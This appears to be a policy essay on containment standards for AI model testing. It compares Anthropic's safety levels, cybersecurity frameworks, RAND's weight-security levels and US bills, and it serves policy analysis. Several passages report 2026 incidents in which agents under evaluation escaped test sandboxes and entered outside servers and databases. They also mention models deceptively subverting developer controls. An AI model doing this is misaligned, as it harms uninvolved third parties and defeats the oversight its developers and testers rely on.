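Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of danger, such as giving information about biological weapons that was too unreliable to be useful. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed some ability to operate on their own. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later, but promised to define each level's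 tests before training models of the level below. It also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

The highest biosafety levels cover microbes that already exist, while Anthropic's higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. In its announcement, Anthropic contrasted its scheme with the "relatively stable BSL system" and expected to revise it often.

The scheme did include "containment risks", the risks of merely possessing a dangerous model, which might be stolen or escape during internal use. The ASL-3 containment measures dealt mostly with theft. Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 for the models that needed them, but these didn't prevent the incidents of 2026 because they weren't designed to stop a test from reaching a stranger's server.

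Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how the levels changed. In October 2024, the company stopped using "ASL" for models and kept it for sets of safeguards, much as biologists distinguish risk groups from biosafety levels. In March 2025, it dropped the promise to define the next level in advance. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy and gave up fixed lists of safeguards for future models, having found them "overly rigid". It still uses the levels to describe the protections on existing models, but for future models it now asks what argument a developer would have to make that the risk is low.

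Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to a combination of problems. Capabilities were hard to measure because its models approached the thresholds without clearly passing them. The models did so well on quick biology tests that Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and the requirements of the higher levels were very hard for one company to meet alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if a careful developer paused while others carried on.

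These are good reasons, and WHO's move away from numbered levels suggests that a body with no commercial interest can also find fixed levels unhelpful. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. But Anthropic was replacing a policy that might have paused its own training. The change needed the approval of its board, in consultation with the trust that helps govern the company, and nobody outside had to agree. A university can't abolish BSL-3 just because it finds the assessment difficult. Anthropic now thinks that third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

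### Levels for tests instead of models

Anthropic's levels depended on what a model could do, which was hard to measure. Evaluators decide what a test will give the model, so they know this in advance. Containment levels could therefore start from the test's design, just as biologists consider the procedure as well as the microbe.

| What the test gives the model | Possible containment |
|---|---|
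| Questions to answer in text | Ordinary account security |
| Tools to run code, on harmless tasks | A container with no outside connection |
| Hacking tasks, with safeguards reduced | Virtual machines on a closed network, with live monitoring |
| The same tasks, with an internet connection | A short list of permitted addresses, a person watching, and approval from outside the team |

The model's abilities would still matter, since a strong enough model might break out of the container in the second row. Evaluators could start with a provisional estimate of those abilities. When there is too little information to judge a risk, CDC advises laboratories to consider extra safeguards until they have more data. For AI, that could mean assuming a new model is more capable than any earlier one and moving its first tests one row down the table. An American proposal from November 2026 would have federal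 agencies set AI hazard levels, and they or anyone else setting such levels could combine the two in this way.

An obvious objection is that many models would get more containment than they turn out to need, and the extra work would slow testing. After Asilomar, this problem eased as experience with recombinant DNA proved reassuring, and NIH began to relax its Guidelines within a few years. AI evaluators can't expect the same, because evidence from earlier models applies less well to each stronger one. But most of the extra work would fall on tests in the last two rows, which are a small share of all tests and the ones most likely to hurt somebody.

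Review would also have to be faster than in biology. A biosafety committee may take weeks to approve a project that will run for years, but Irregular often has only two or three days for an entire job. A committee for AI tests, with some members from outside the lab, could approve a few standard set-ups in advance for testers to reuse. It would then need to meet at short notice only when someone wanted to depart from them, for example by connecting a test to the internet.

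## What do cybersecurity frameworks teach?

AI tests run on ordinary computers and networks, and organisations have been writing rules to secure those for decades. Four of the best-known sets of rules came from a government agency, a group of payment card companies, an international standards committee and a defence ministry. They show how long each kind of author takes to write rules and why organisations comply, though none covers an AI test that reaches outsiders.

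### NIST met its deadline

On 12 February 2013, President Obama ordered NIST to produce a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and gave it a year. NIST asked the public for information, held five open workshops around the country and released a preliminary version for comment in October. It published the Cybersecurity Framework exactly one year after the order.

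NIST could work this fast partly because the framework is voluntary. It sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), lists the outcomes for each, and refers readers to existing standards for the methods. Each organisation decides how fully to apply it and can't pass or fail, so companies had little reason to fight over the text.

Governments and companies later began to require or reward use of the framework. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it, and many companies wrote it into contracts with their suppliers. In 2018 Ohio gave businesses a defence against some lawsuits after a data breach if their security programme reasonably conformed to this framework or another on the state's list. NIST published revisions in 2018 and 2024. It is hard to say whether the framework has made infrastructure safer, because for years officials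 didn't know who was using it. The Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that most of the nine federal agencies with lead responsibility for critical sectors had no method for finding out.

### Card companies write rules for shops

In the early 2000s, each payment card company had its own security programme, so a shop that took several cards faced several sets of rules. Irregular would face a similar problem if each lab set its own containment rules. In December 2004, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB merged their requirements into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). This came about three years after Visa launched its own programme in 2001. PCI DSS is much more specific than NIST's framework. For example, it forbids merchants to keep a card's security code after a payment has gone through.

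A council that the five card companies founded in 2006 maintains the standard, but the companies enforce it through contracts with the banks that process payments, and those banks enforce it through contracts with merchants. A merchant that doesn't comply can be fined or lose the ability to take cards. The largest merchants generally need a formal assessment every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

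Labs can bind testing firms the way card companies bind retailers. But the card companies wrote PCI DSS mainly for other businesses, and retailers told Congress in 2009 that it pushed the cost of securing the payment system onto them. A containment standard also has to bind the labs, and no lab depends on another the way a shop depends on Visa. Card companies and banks also lose money to fraud, which gives them a reason to want a standard that works. The owner of a server that an agent breaks into has no comparable role in setting or enforcing a containment standard.

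The record of cybersecurity frameworks is mixed. Assessors had found Heartland Payment Systems compliant with the payment card industry's security standard before intruders stole the details of about 130 million cards in 2008. Target was certified in September 2013, about two months before thieves began taking 40 million card numbers. Visa had said in 2009 that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. Even if true, this is weak evidence that the standard works, because an investigator who already knows where the thieves got in will nearly always find a requirement that someone neglected. A containment standard could become unfalsifiable in the same way if the people who wrote it blamed every escape on a failure to follow it.

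### A certificate that lasts three years

ISO/IEC 27001, the main formal standard for information security, also started from an existing text. Britain's trade department published a code of practice in 1993, which became a British standard two years later. A second part, with requirements that an auditor could check, followed in 1998. *Human Behaviour as an aspect of Cyber Security Assurance* (2016) notes that ISO/IEC 27001 was initially known as BS 7799-2, the name of that second part. The international version came out in 2005, twelve years after the first code. ETSI adopted Britain's AI security code in about three months, so starting from an existing text can make adoption fast but doesn't guarantee it.

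The standard requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose suitable controls from a list, justify any it leaves out, and keep improving. A certification company then audits the result. A certificate is valid for three years, after which the holder needs a renewal audit. *No Silver Bullet* (2025) reports a debate over how fully a certificate reflects a company's security. Most of the pressure to get certified comes from customers. *Assessing and Improving Cybersecurity Maturity for SMEs* (2020) cites an ISO survey in which the number of certificates rose 21% between 2015 and 2016, from 27,536 to 33,290.

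The weak point for containment is that the organisation also chooses what the certificate covers. A lab could certify the systems that hold its customers' data and leave out the machines on which it tests models. A containment standard would have to set its own scope, for instance every system that a model under test can reach, including a contractor's. The three-year term is also too long, because even with lighter audits in between, a certificate could remain valid through several generations of models.

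### The Pentagon and its suppliers

The US Department of Defense has spent more than a decade trying to find out whether its suppliers follow its security rules. Since the end of 2017, its contracts have required companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information to meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. For years it relied mostly on the companies' own reports of whether they complied. In January 2021, a contractor called MORSECORP reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142. MORSECORP corrected its score eleven months later, after the government had subpoenaed it, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

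The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to replace such promises with checks. It has three levels, and a contractor must reach the level its contract specifies. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) dates the programme to 2019, and Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* puts its final rule in October 2024. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. The second, due a year later, would have required outside assessments of contractors that handle the sensitive information.

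On 13 July 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) suspended the second phase before it started and set up a task force to review the whole programme. Contractors still assess themselves, either every year against 15 basic requirements or every three years against the full 110, and the government checks some of them.

Cost was the main reason. According to SC Media, government research suggested that the second phase would drive many businesses out of defence work, and small firms faced an estimated bill of more than $7 billion. There were also too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that there were about 100, while experts wanted thousands. Under the 2024 rule, an estimated 76,000 organisations would need an outside assessment every three years. Each of the 100 assessors would have to complete about 250 a year,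 or one every working day. Containment assessments would be far easier to staff, because only a few dozen organisations run the most dangerous tests.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the review drew more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. More than half favoured the pause. But the department had asked the contractors who would have to pay for the assessments, so their answers are poor evidence about whether assessments work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, argued more convincingly that "Compliance doesn't equal security". An assessment shows how a firm stood on one day, while the threat keeps changing. She also complained that CMMC protects data but doesn't cover the machinery on a production line. An AI test environment can change even faster than a supplier's network, so a yearly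 assessment would miss most of the set-ups a lab uses.

Critics of the pause also have interests at stake. Arrington (2026), who led the programme in its early years, argues against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two surveys of defence contractors, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which both sell compliance products or services. Still, the MORSECORP case shows that the gap between a contractor's confidence in its compliance and its ability to prove it can be very large.

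Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, quotes the task force's aim to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens", so the old plan is unlikely to return unchanged.

| Rule | Author | Time to first edition | Why organisations comply | Record |
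|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Government agency, after open workshops | 12 months | Federal orders, contracts, some legal protection | Influential, but officials did not measure its use for years |
| PCI DSS | Five card companies | About 3 years after Visa's own programme | Contracts, with fines or loss of card payments | Large breaches at firms that had passed |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | International committee, from a British text | 12 years after the British code | Customers ask for the certificate | Widespread, but holders choose its scope |
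| CMMC | Defence ministry | About 5 years to the final rule | Condition of a contract | Outside assessment suspended before it became compulsory |

### Do compliant firms suffer fewer breaches?

Nobody has shown convincingly how much any of these four rules reduces breaches. Comparing firms that comply with firms that don't is unreliable, because compliance is often voluntary and careful firms are more likely to comply.

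Suppose half of all firms are careful and have a 2% chance of a breach each year, while the other half are careless and have a 6% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones get a certificate that doesn't change their risk. The certified group will then have a breach rate of 2.8% and the uncertified group 5.2%, so certified firms will appear 46% safer.

Cyber Essentials is a basic security certificate that suppliers need for some British public contracts. Government figures indicate that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls are sensible, so they probably cause some of that difference, but the figure can't show how much.

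Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by studying the controls instead of the firms. For *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) obtained a security company's reports on 50 real incidents, 45 of which were detailed enough to use. For each one, a researcher diagrammed the events that led to the breach and marked where a control could have interrupted them. A second researcher reviewed the diagram, and a third settled disagreements. The scheme's five controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, could have stopped most attacks at an early stage. Once an attacker was further inside, an organisation often needed other measures as well, including backups, logging and monitoring. Badva and colleagues also cite a 2015 study, which found that the controls would have dealt with 131 of 200 known software weaknesses.

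These studies show what controls can do when they work, but not how often certified firms keep them working, which was the problem at Heartland and Target. All 45 incidents were successful attacks, so they also don't show how many attacks the controls had already prevented. The finding about later stages still applies to containment. Blocking the connection is the most valuable single measure, but a standard that required nothing else would not help once an agent was online.

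In 2013, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson studied 243 American hospitals, using statistical models that allowed breaches and compliance to influence each other. They found that compliance improved actual security at hospitals whose security operations were immature, but not at mature ones. The hospitals reported their own compliance, which makes that measure less reliable. If the pattern holds elsewhere, containment is a promising subject for a basic standard, because even a sophisticated company can be inexperienced at containing tests. Anthropic was good at general security in the spring of 2026, yet it overlooked outside evaluations in its security drive.

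Bias can also make compliant firms look worse, because a firm that keeps good records in order to comply will discover breaches that a careless firm never notices. *Human Behaviour as an aspect of Cyber Security Assurance* argues that broad standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 are ineffective for cybersecurity, citing the number of publicised breaches. To draw that conclusion, we would also need to know how many compliant organisations avoided a breach.

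The second phase of CMMC might have produced better evidence if it had not been suspended. Thousands of firms would have had to start passing an outside assessment on a fixed date, so researchers could have compared firms that renewed their contracts shortly before that date with firms that renewed shortly after.

### Five levels of protection against theft

Labs have adopted a set of security levels written by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, rather than by an official body. RAND's report (2024) covers how to protect a model's weights, the learned parameters that hold its abilities. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

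The report sorts attackers into five categories, from amateurs to the most capable states, each with a matching security level. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and, with the help of experts, scores how likely each kind of attacker is to succeed with each. A defence against a method generally belongs to the lowest level whose matching attacker could plausibly use that method. For example, eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond the three weakest kinds of attacker, so a lab needs defences against them only at the two highest levels.

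| Level | Attacker that the system can probably stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers and never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
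| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL3 lab also needs everything in SL1 and SL2. They also draw on official rules. SL3 includes the NIST requirements that defence contractors must meet and anticipates the highest level of CMMC.

RAND describes SL5 as currently impossible to achieve. Its experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed widely about the last two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The higher levels are therefore based more on educated judgement than on established practice.

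Five of the report's six authors worked at RAND. The sixth was Dan Lahav, Irregular's co-founder, and Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* presents the report as his joint work with RAND. The team interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom were senior staff at frontier AI companies. So the organisations that would have to meet the levels helped shape them, as did the head of a firm that tests models for them. Two peer reviewers, one of them at RAND, checked the work, but there was no public comment period or vote. RAND itself calls the levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

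### How the levels spread

Labs and policy writers still used the levels as a reference point. According to the newsletter ailabwatch, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection "generally aligned with" SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. *Safety Security Framework*, a template that METR produced for developers, calls for at least SL3. A March 2025 draft of the EU's Code of Practice did the same, but the final text describes the attackers without using RAND's label. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new laws and treaties, suggests that governments could tighten such protections over time and gives RAND's levels as its example.

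Other groups then built on the scheme. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security staff from frontier labs, published a first draft of a standard for the top level in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thank senior security managers at Anthropic and OpenAI and two people at Irregular, but note that this does not imply endorsement. In the talk *Security*, a speaker who helped write the draft assumed that most of the audience had already read the RAND report. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to protecting technical know-how.

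The timing helps explain this success. Several labs had promised security in proportion to a model's danger without working out what that meant, and RAND's levels, numbered one to five, were easy to write into a policy. RAND also had a good argument against letting each lab define its own needs, which is that flexible frameworks like NIST's let organisations arrive at "wildly different conceptions" of adequate security. RAND accepts this where an organisation mainly endangers itself, but sees a problem where its failures could harm society. A containment failure could harm society, so a containment standard should probably be closer to RAND's levels than to NIST's framework.

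However, a label that anyone can use for free is also easy to misuse. ailabwatch criticizes DeepMind for only recommending the levels, giving no details and offering outsiders no way to hold it to them. According to the 2025 proposal for laws and treaties, no company had yet reached even SL3. No one is responsible for keeping the levels consistent, so the Task Force's version of SL5 could diverge from RAND's.

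A containment rule could spread the same way, as could the Frontier Model Forum's severity scale for jailbreaks. If Irregular publishes its white paper before anyone else has a usable text, labs may start citing it simply because it exists. A public institute that wants to prevent this needs to be the first to publish a document specific enough to cite.

### Keeping a thief out and keeping a model in

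RAND's report deals only with the theft or copying of weights, so its security levels can't simply serve as containment levels. The attacker it considers is trying to get the weights, whereas a model under test is already inside the system and can do harm without taking them.

Stealing a model's weights also requires moving far more data than an agent needs to cause harm. Limiting the speed of outgoing data works well against theft because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. A thief would need about 93 days to copy a single terabyte over a link that carries one megabit per second. An agent could use the same link to send a ten-kilobyte message, which is long enough for a false tip to the police, in less than a tenth of a second. Containment therefore needs to control where data goes and what it does when it arrives, as well as how much leaves.

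Another difference is that a lab protecting its weights can reduce the number of people and programs with access and restrict what each may do, while an evaluator must give a possibly hostile program enough freedom to show what it can do. The closest match to such a program in RAND's scheme is the insider at SL3. Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against state attackers to help considerably, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for such models.

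Cybersecurity and containment requirements overlap at the top of the scale. The Task Force's network has no connection to the outside world, and AI models run their experiments in confined areas within it. Most of the 2026 incidents could not have happened there. But evaluators couldn't use that network for tests they think need the live internet, and RAND considered full SL5 out of reach in 2024. Labs can also keep an agent offline without the armed guards and shielded rooms of SL5.

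RAND's list of 38 attacks is still useful for containment. It includes "incorrect configuration", which left Irregular's environment open two years after Lahav helped write the list. The lapse shows that knowing about a weakness doesn't mean anyone has checked for it.

RAND's method is the most useful thing to borrow. A rule-maker could list the ways a model might affect the outside world during a test, estimate which models could use each one, and assign defences accordingly. Some entries would be new, such as a model persuading a staff member to open a connection. The estimates would go out of date much faster than RAND's, because a lab can replace its strongest model within months, while a state's hackers improve over years.

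## Who can make the rules binding and check them?

RAND's security levels spread through the industry without binding anyone, and labs could also cite a containment standard without following it. To prevent that, somebody has to check whether labs comply, and somebody has to be able to penalise those that don't. American legislators are now debating both jobs, though mostly for finished models.

### From a text to an obligation

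A statute is the most direct way to make the rules binding, since it applies to every developer in the legislature's territory, whether or not the developer agrees. Legislators can't revise a statute every few months, so they often refer to a standard that another body maintains. American federal regulations do this too, but each reference covers only the edition that the agency approved. A regulation citing a 2027 containment standard would keep requiring the 2027 version until the agency amended the regulation, even if the standards body had replaced that version twice. This delay is acceptable for lasting duties, but not for settings that change with each new model.

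A government can also require companies that sell to it to comply, as the Pentagon did with its suppliers, and labs already bind testing firms by contract. Neither route has to wait for a new law, but both leave out the people with the most at stake. For example, the owner of a server that Claude entered would ordinarily have no right to enforce a contract between Anthropic and Irregular.

Liability law gives that owner a claim, at least in theory. Under ordinary negligence rules, the owner would have to show that the lab or its contractor took less than reasonable care and that this caused a loss. A published containment standard would help, since the owner could point to the step that the lab skipped. But the lab holds the logs, the loss may be smaller than the legal fees, and some victims never learn that anything happened. Liability therefore needs to be paired with a duty to tell victims.

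Some members of Congress want to make it easier to hold AI developers liable for harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes an October draft from a House Democrat that would help people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Another House proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The liability passage in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is narrower, dealing mainly with AI for defence and covering companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems. That passage probably wouldn't cover an honest misunderstanding about an internet connection, like the one between Anthropic and Irregular, but the SAFE AI Act could.

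Insurance can turn liability into routine checks, because insurers want to know what they are covering. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance each year of a containment failure that costs outsiders $5 million. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair annual premium is $500,000. If inspected containment cut the chance to 2%, the premium could fall to $100,000, and the lab would save money as long as the inspection cost less than $400,000 a year. But no insurer has enough records to estimate these figures with confidence. Insurers also dislike risks that produce many claims at once, and one contractor's mistake can affect several labs together, as it did in 2026. A legislature could require insurance for the riskiest tests, which would at least help a firm as small as Irregular compensate its victims.

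### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

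SB 53 does not require a lab to isolate a test, check a connection or warn a victim, but it can make a lab's own containment rules legally binding. If Anthropic put its conditions for testers into its framework, it would risk a penalty for ignoring them. That risk gives a lab's lawyers another reason to keep the framework vague. A more promising clause requires the framework to explain how the developer takes account of national standards, international standards and industry best practice. If NIST or ISO issued a containment standard, every large lab would immediately have to address it in public.

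The reporting duty is less useful. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls also counts, but only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A lab could reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report most of what happened in 2026. The law doesn't cover Irregular or AISI, because they don't train frontier models.

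New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor's amendments brought it close to California's law, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, a supervising office in the Department of Financial Services and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have been better for containment because it counted a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. In their final form, neither New York's law nor California's requires containment.

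California still has choices to make in implementing SB 53, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that they will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI also asks for an injunction, so a judge could impose containment duties on OpenAI before any legislature imposes them on all labs.

### The proposals in Washington

None of the federal proposals had become law by 4 December 2026, and they differ widely on who would do each job.

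| Proposal | Who writes | Who checks | Who enforces | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | Congress sets a duty of care, with details undecided | Undecided, though the commerce secretary could demand proof | The government could block a release, and the company could go to court | No text published by mid-September |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and outside testers, with an independent audit before release | Undecided | Principles only, from October |
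| FRONTIER Act | Developers write their own frameworks | Private verifiers with a government licence | Federal and participating state attorneys general | Revised House bill |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Private verifiers | The government, which must approve each release | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the labs | The commerce secretary, with civil penalties | House discussion draft |
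| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies | Federal examiners inside the labs | Civil liability and penalties, with no enforcer named | Proposal with no named sponsor |

The Senate majority leader, John Thune, has been negotiating an AI bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary could ask them to prove that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A duty of care would remain useful as models improve, because what counts as reasonable would change with them. Its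 weakness is that a tester may not know what the duty requires until an official or a court decides. Hashim and colleagues did not include this draft among the three serious bills they counted in December.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has no part in those talks, but her framework comes closest to asking for a containment standard. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists "autonomous agents escaping secure testing environments" among the risks that NIST's standards must address. A committee aide suggested in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that private testers might have the expertise to test whether agents can escape, while weapons risks might need national security experts. That division makes sense for measuring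 a model's abilities, but it would be a poor way to check containment if the private testers had built the environments themselves. Cantwell's framework looks more likely to become a bill than it did in October, because Democrats take control of Congress in January and she may chair the committee.

The House plans began with a June draft, the Great American AI Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to LawAI, the draft included $100 million a year for CAISI, incident reporting similar to SB 53's, and regular audits by private "independent verification organizations". In July, the two lawmakers proposed the FRONTIER Act, which kept the private verifiers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) states that each very large developer would have to retain a verifier, and that a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Verifiers would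 report to CAISI at least twice a year, and an attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and it still sets no binding safety standards.

The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), at least covers the testing stage, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing or using a model as well as from releasing it. But the threshold is again 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The break-ins of 2026 fell far below that, so a lab could argue that it had managed its catastrophic risks well even while its agents were entering small companies' databases.

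The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes further than the other two bills. Government evaluators would test models before a lab used them internally, as well as before release. That is earlier than in most proposals, but a lab may run its own dangerous tests even earlier. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions models breaking out of test environments and quotes Jacobs as saying, "No industry gets to police itself." Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the bill's biggest problem, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of one major release about every 110 days. At that rate, labs would release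 about five more models before those measures took effect.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible and says it has advocated them since June.

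### Hazard levels from an unnamed author

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* names no author or organisation, so readers can't judge whose interests it reflects or whether anyone in Congress intends to introduce it. Its plan is still worth considering because it takes the idea of graded hazards further than the bills do.

Within six months, federal agencies would publish a common scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would also test it against real incidents. Each level would have its own safeguards. The scale would be modeled on the biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories.

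The Department of Energy's categories for its nuclear facilities may suit containment better. They are based on what could happen if radioactive material got out and nothing stopped it. Category 1 facilities could cause significant harm beyond the site, Category 2 elsewhere on the site, and Category 3 only close to the release. The category largely depends on how much material the building holds, which inspectors can measure. An AI version could rank tests by what the model could reach if the sandbox failed completely, which evaluators would know before the test. A test on a machine with no route to any network would rank low however capable the model was, while a test on a machine that shared a network with a lab's other research would rank high.

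Six months is a short time for so many agencies to agree, given that the White House took more than 14 months over its policy on dangerous pathogen research. According to the text's summary, the scale would also rank models by danger, which would raise the same difficulty Anthropic had with its safety levels. The agencies could avoid some of this difficulty by ranking tests first.

### Government standards, industry practice and state law

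On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals, including the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Their letter also asks for compulsory independent audits, including before companies deploy models internally. The signatories, who range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, cite the summer's incidents as evidence that voluntary promises go only as far as companies allow. This is a good argument for having the government enforce the rules, but a weaker one for having it draft them, since the most detailed containment rules so far came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

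Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) is closer to the coalition's position than one might expect. Microsoft wants compulsory government testing before the most advanced models are released, with governments setting the standards and keeping authority over important decisions. But it wants them to build on practices already emerging in industry and to involve industry experts from the start. Microsoft helped found the Frontier Model Forum, so some of those practices are its own. For containment, starting from industry's text would save months, provided that officials also asked what it left out, especially deadlines for warning victims.

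The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects mainly to having many regulators. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as a single statute that overrides state laws. He calls a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", and Cruz has made a similar complaint. The June House draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the state laws and then override them (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

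The coalition wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and for now that view prevails. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws, and they call this a remarkable shift.

Differences between state laws have so far added little burden for containment. A lab that reports within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Londono's argument would be stronger if states began to prescribe the design of test environments, because a firm with three days for a job can't build a separate one for each state. But if Congress overrode the states before setting its own containment duty, it would remove the little indirect pressure that SB 53 provides.

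### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to hire its own verifier. Anthropic's draft would let labs pay their evaluators, as long as payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this condition is too weak.

Many polluting factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned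 more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors working under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

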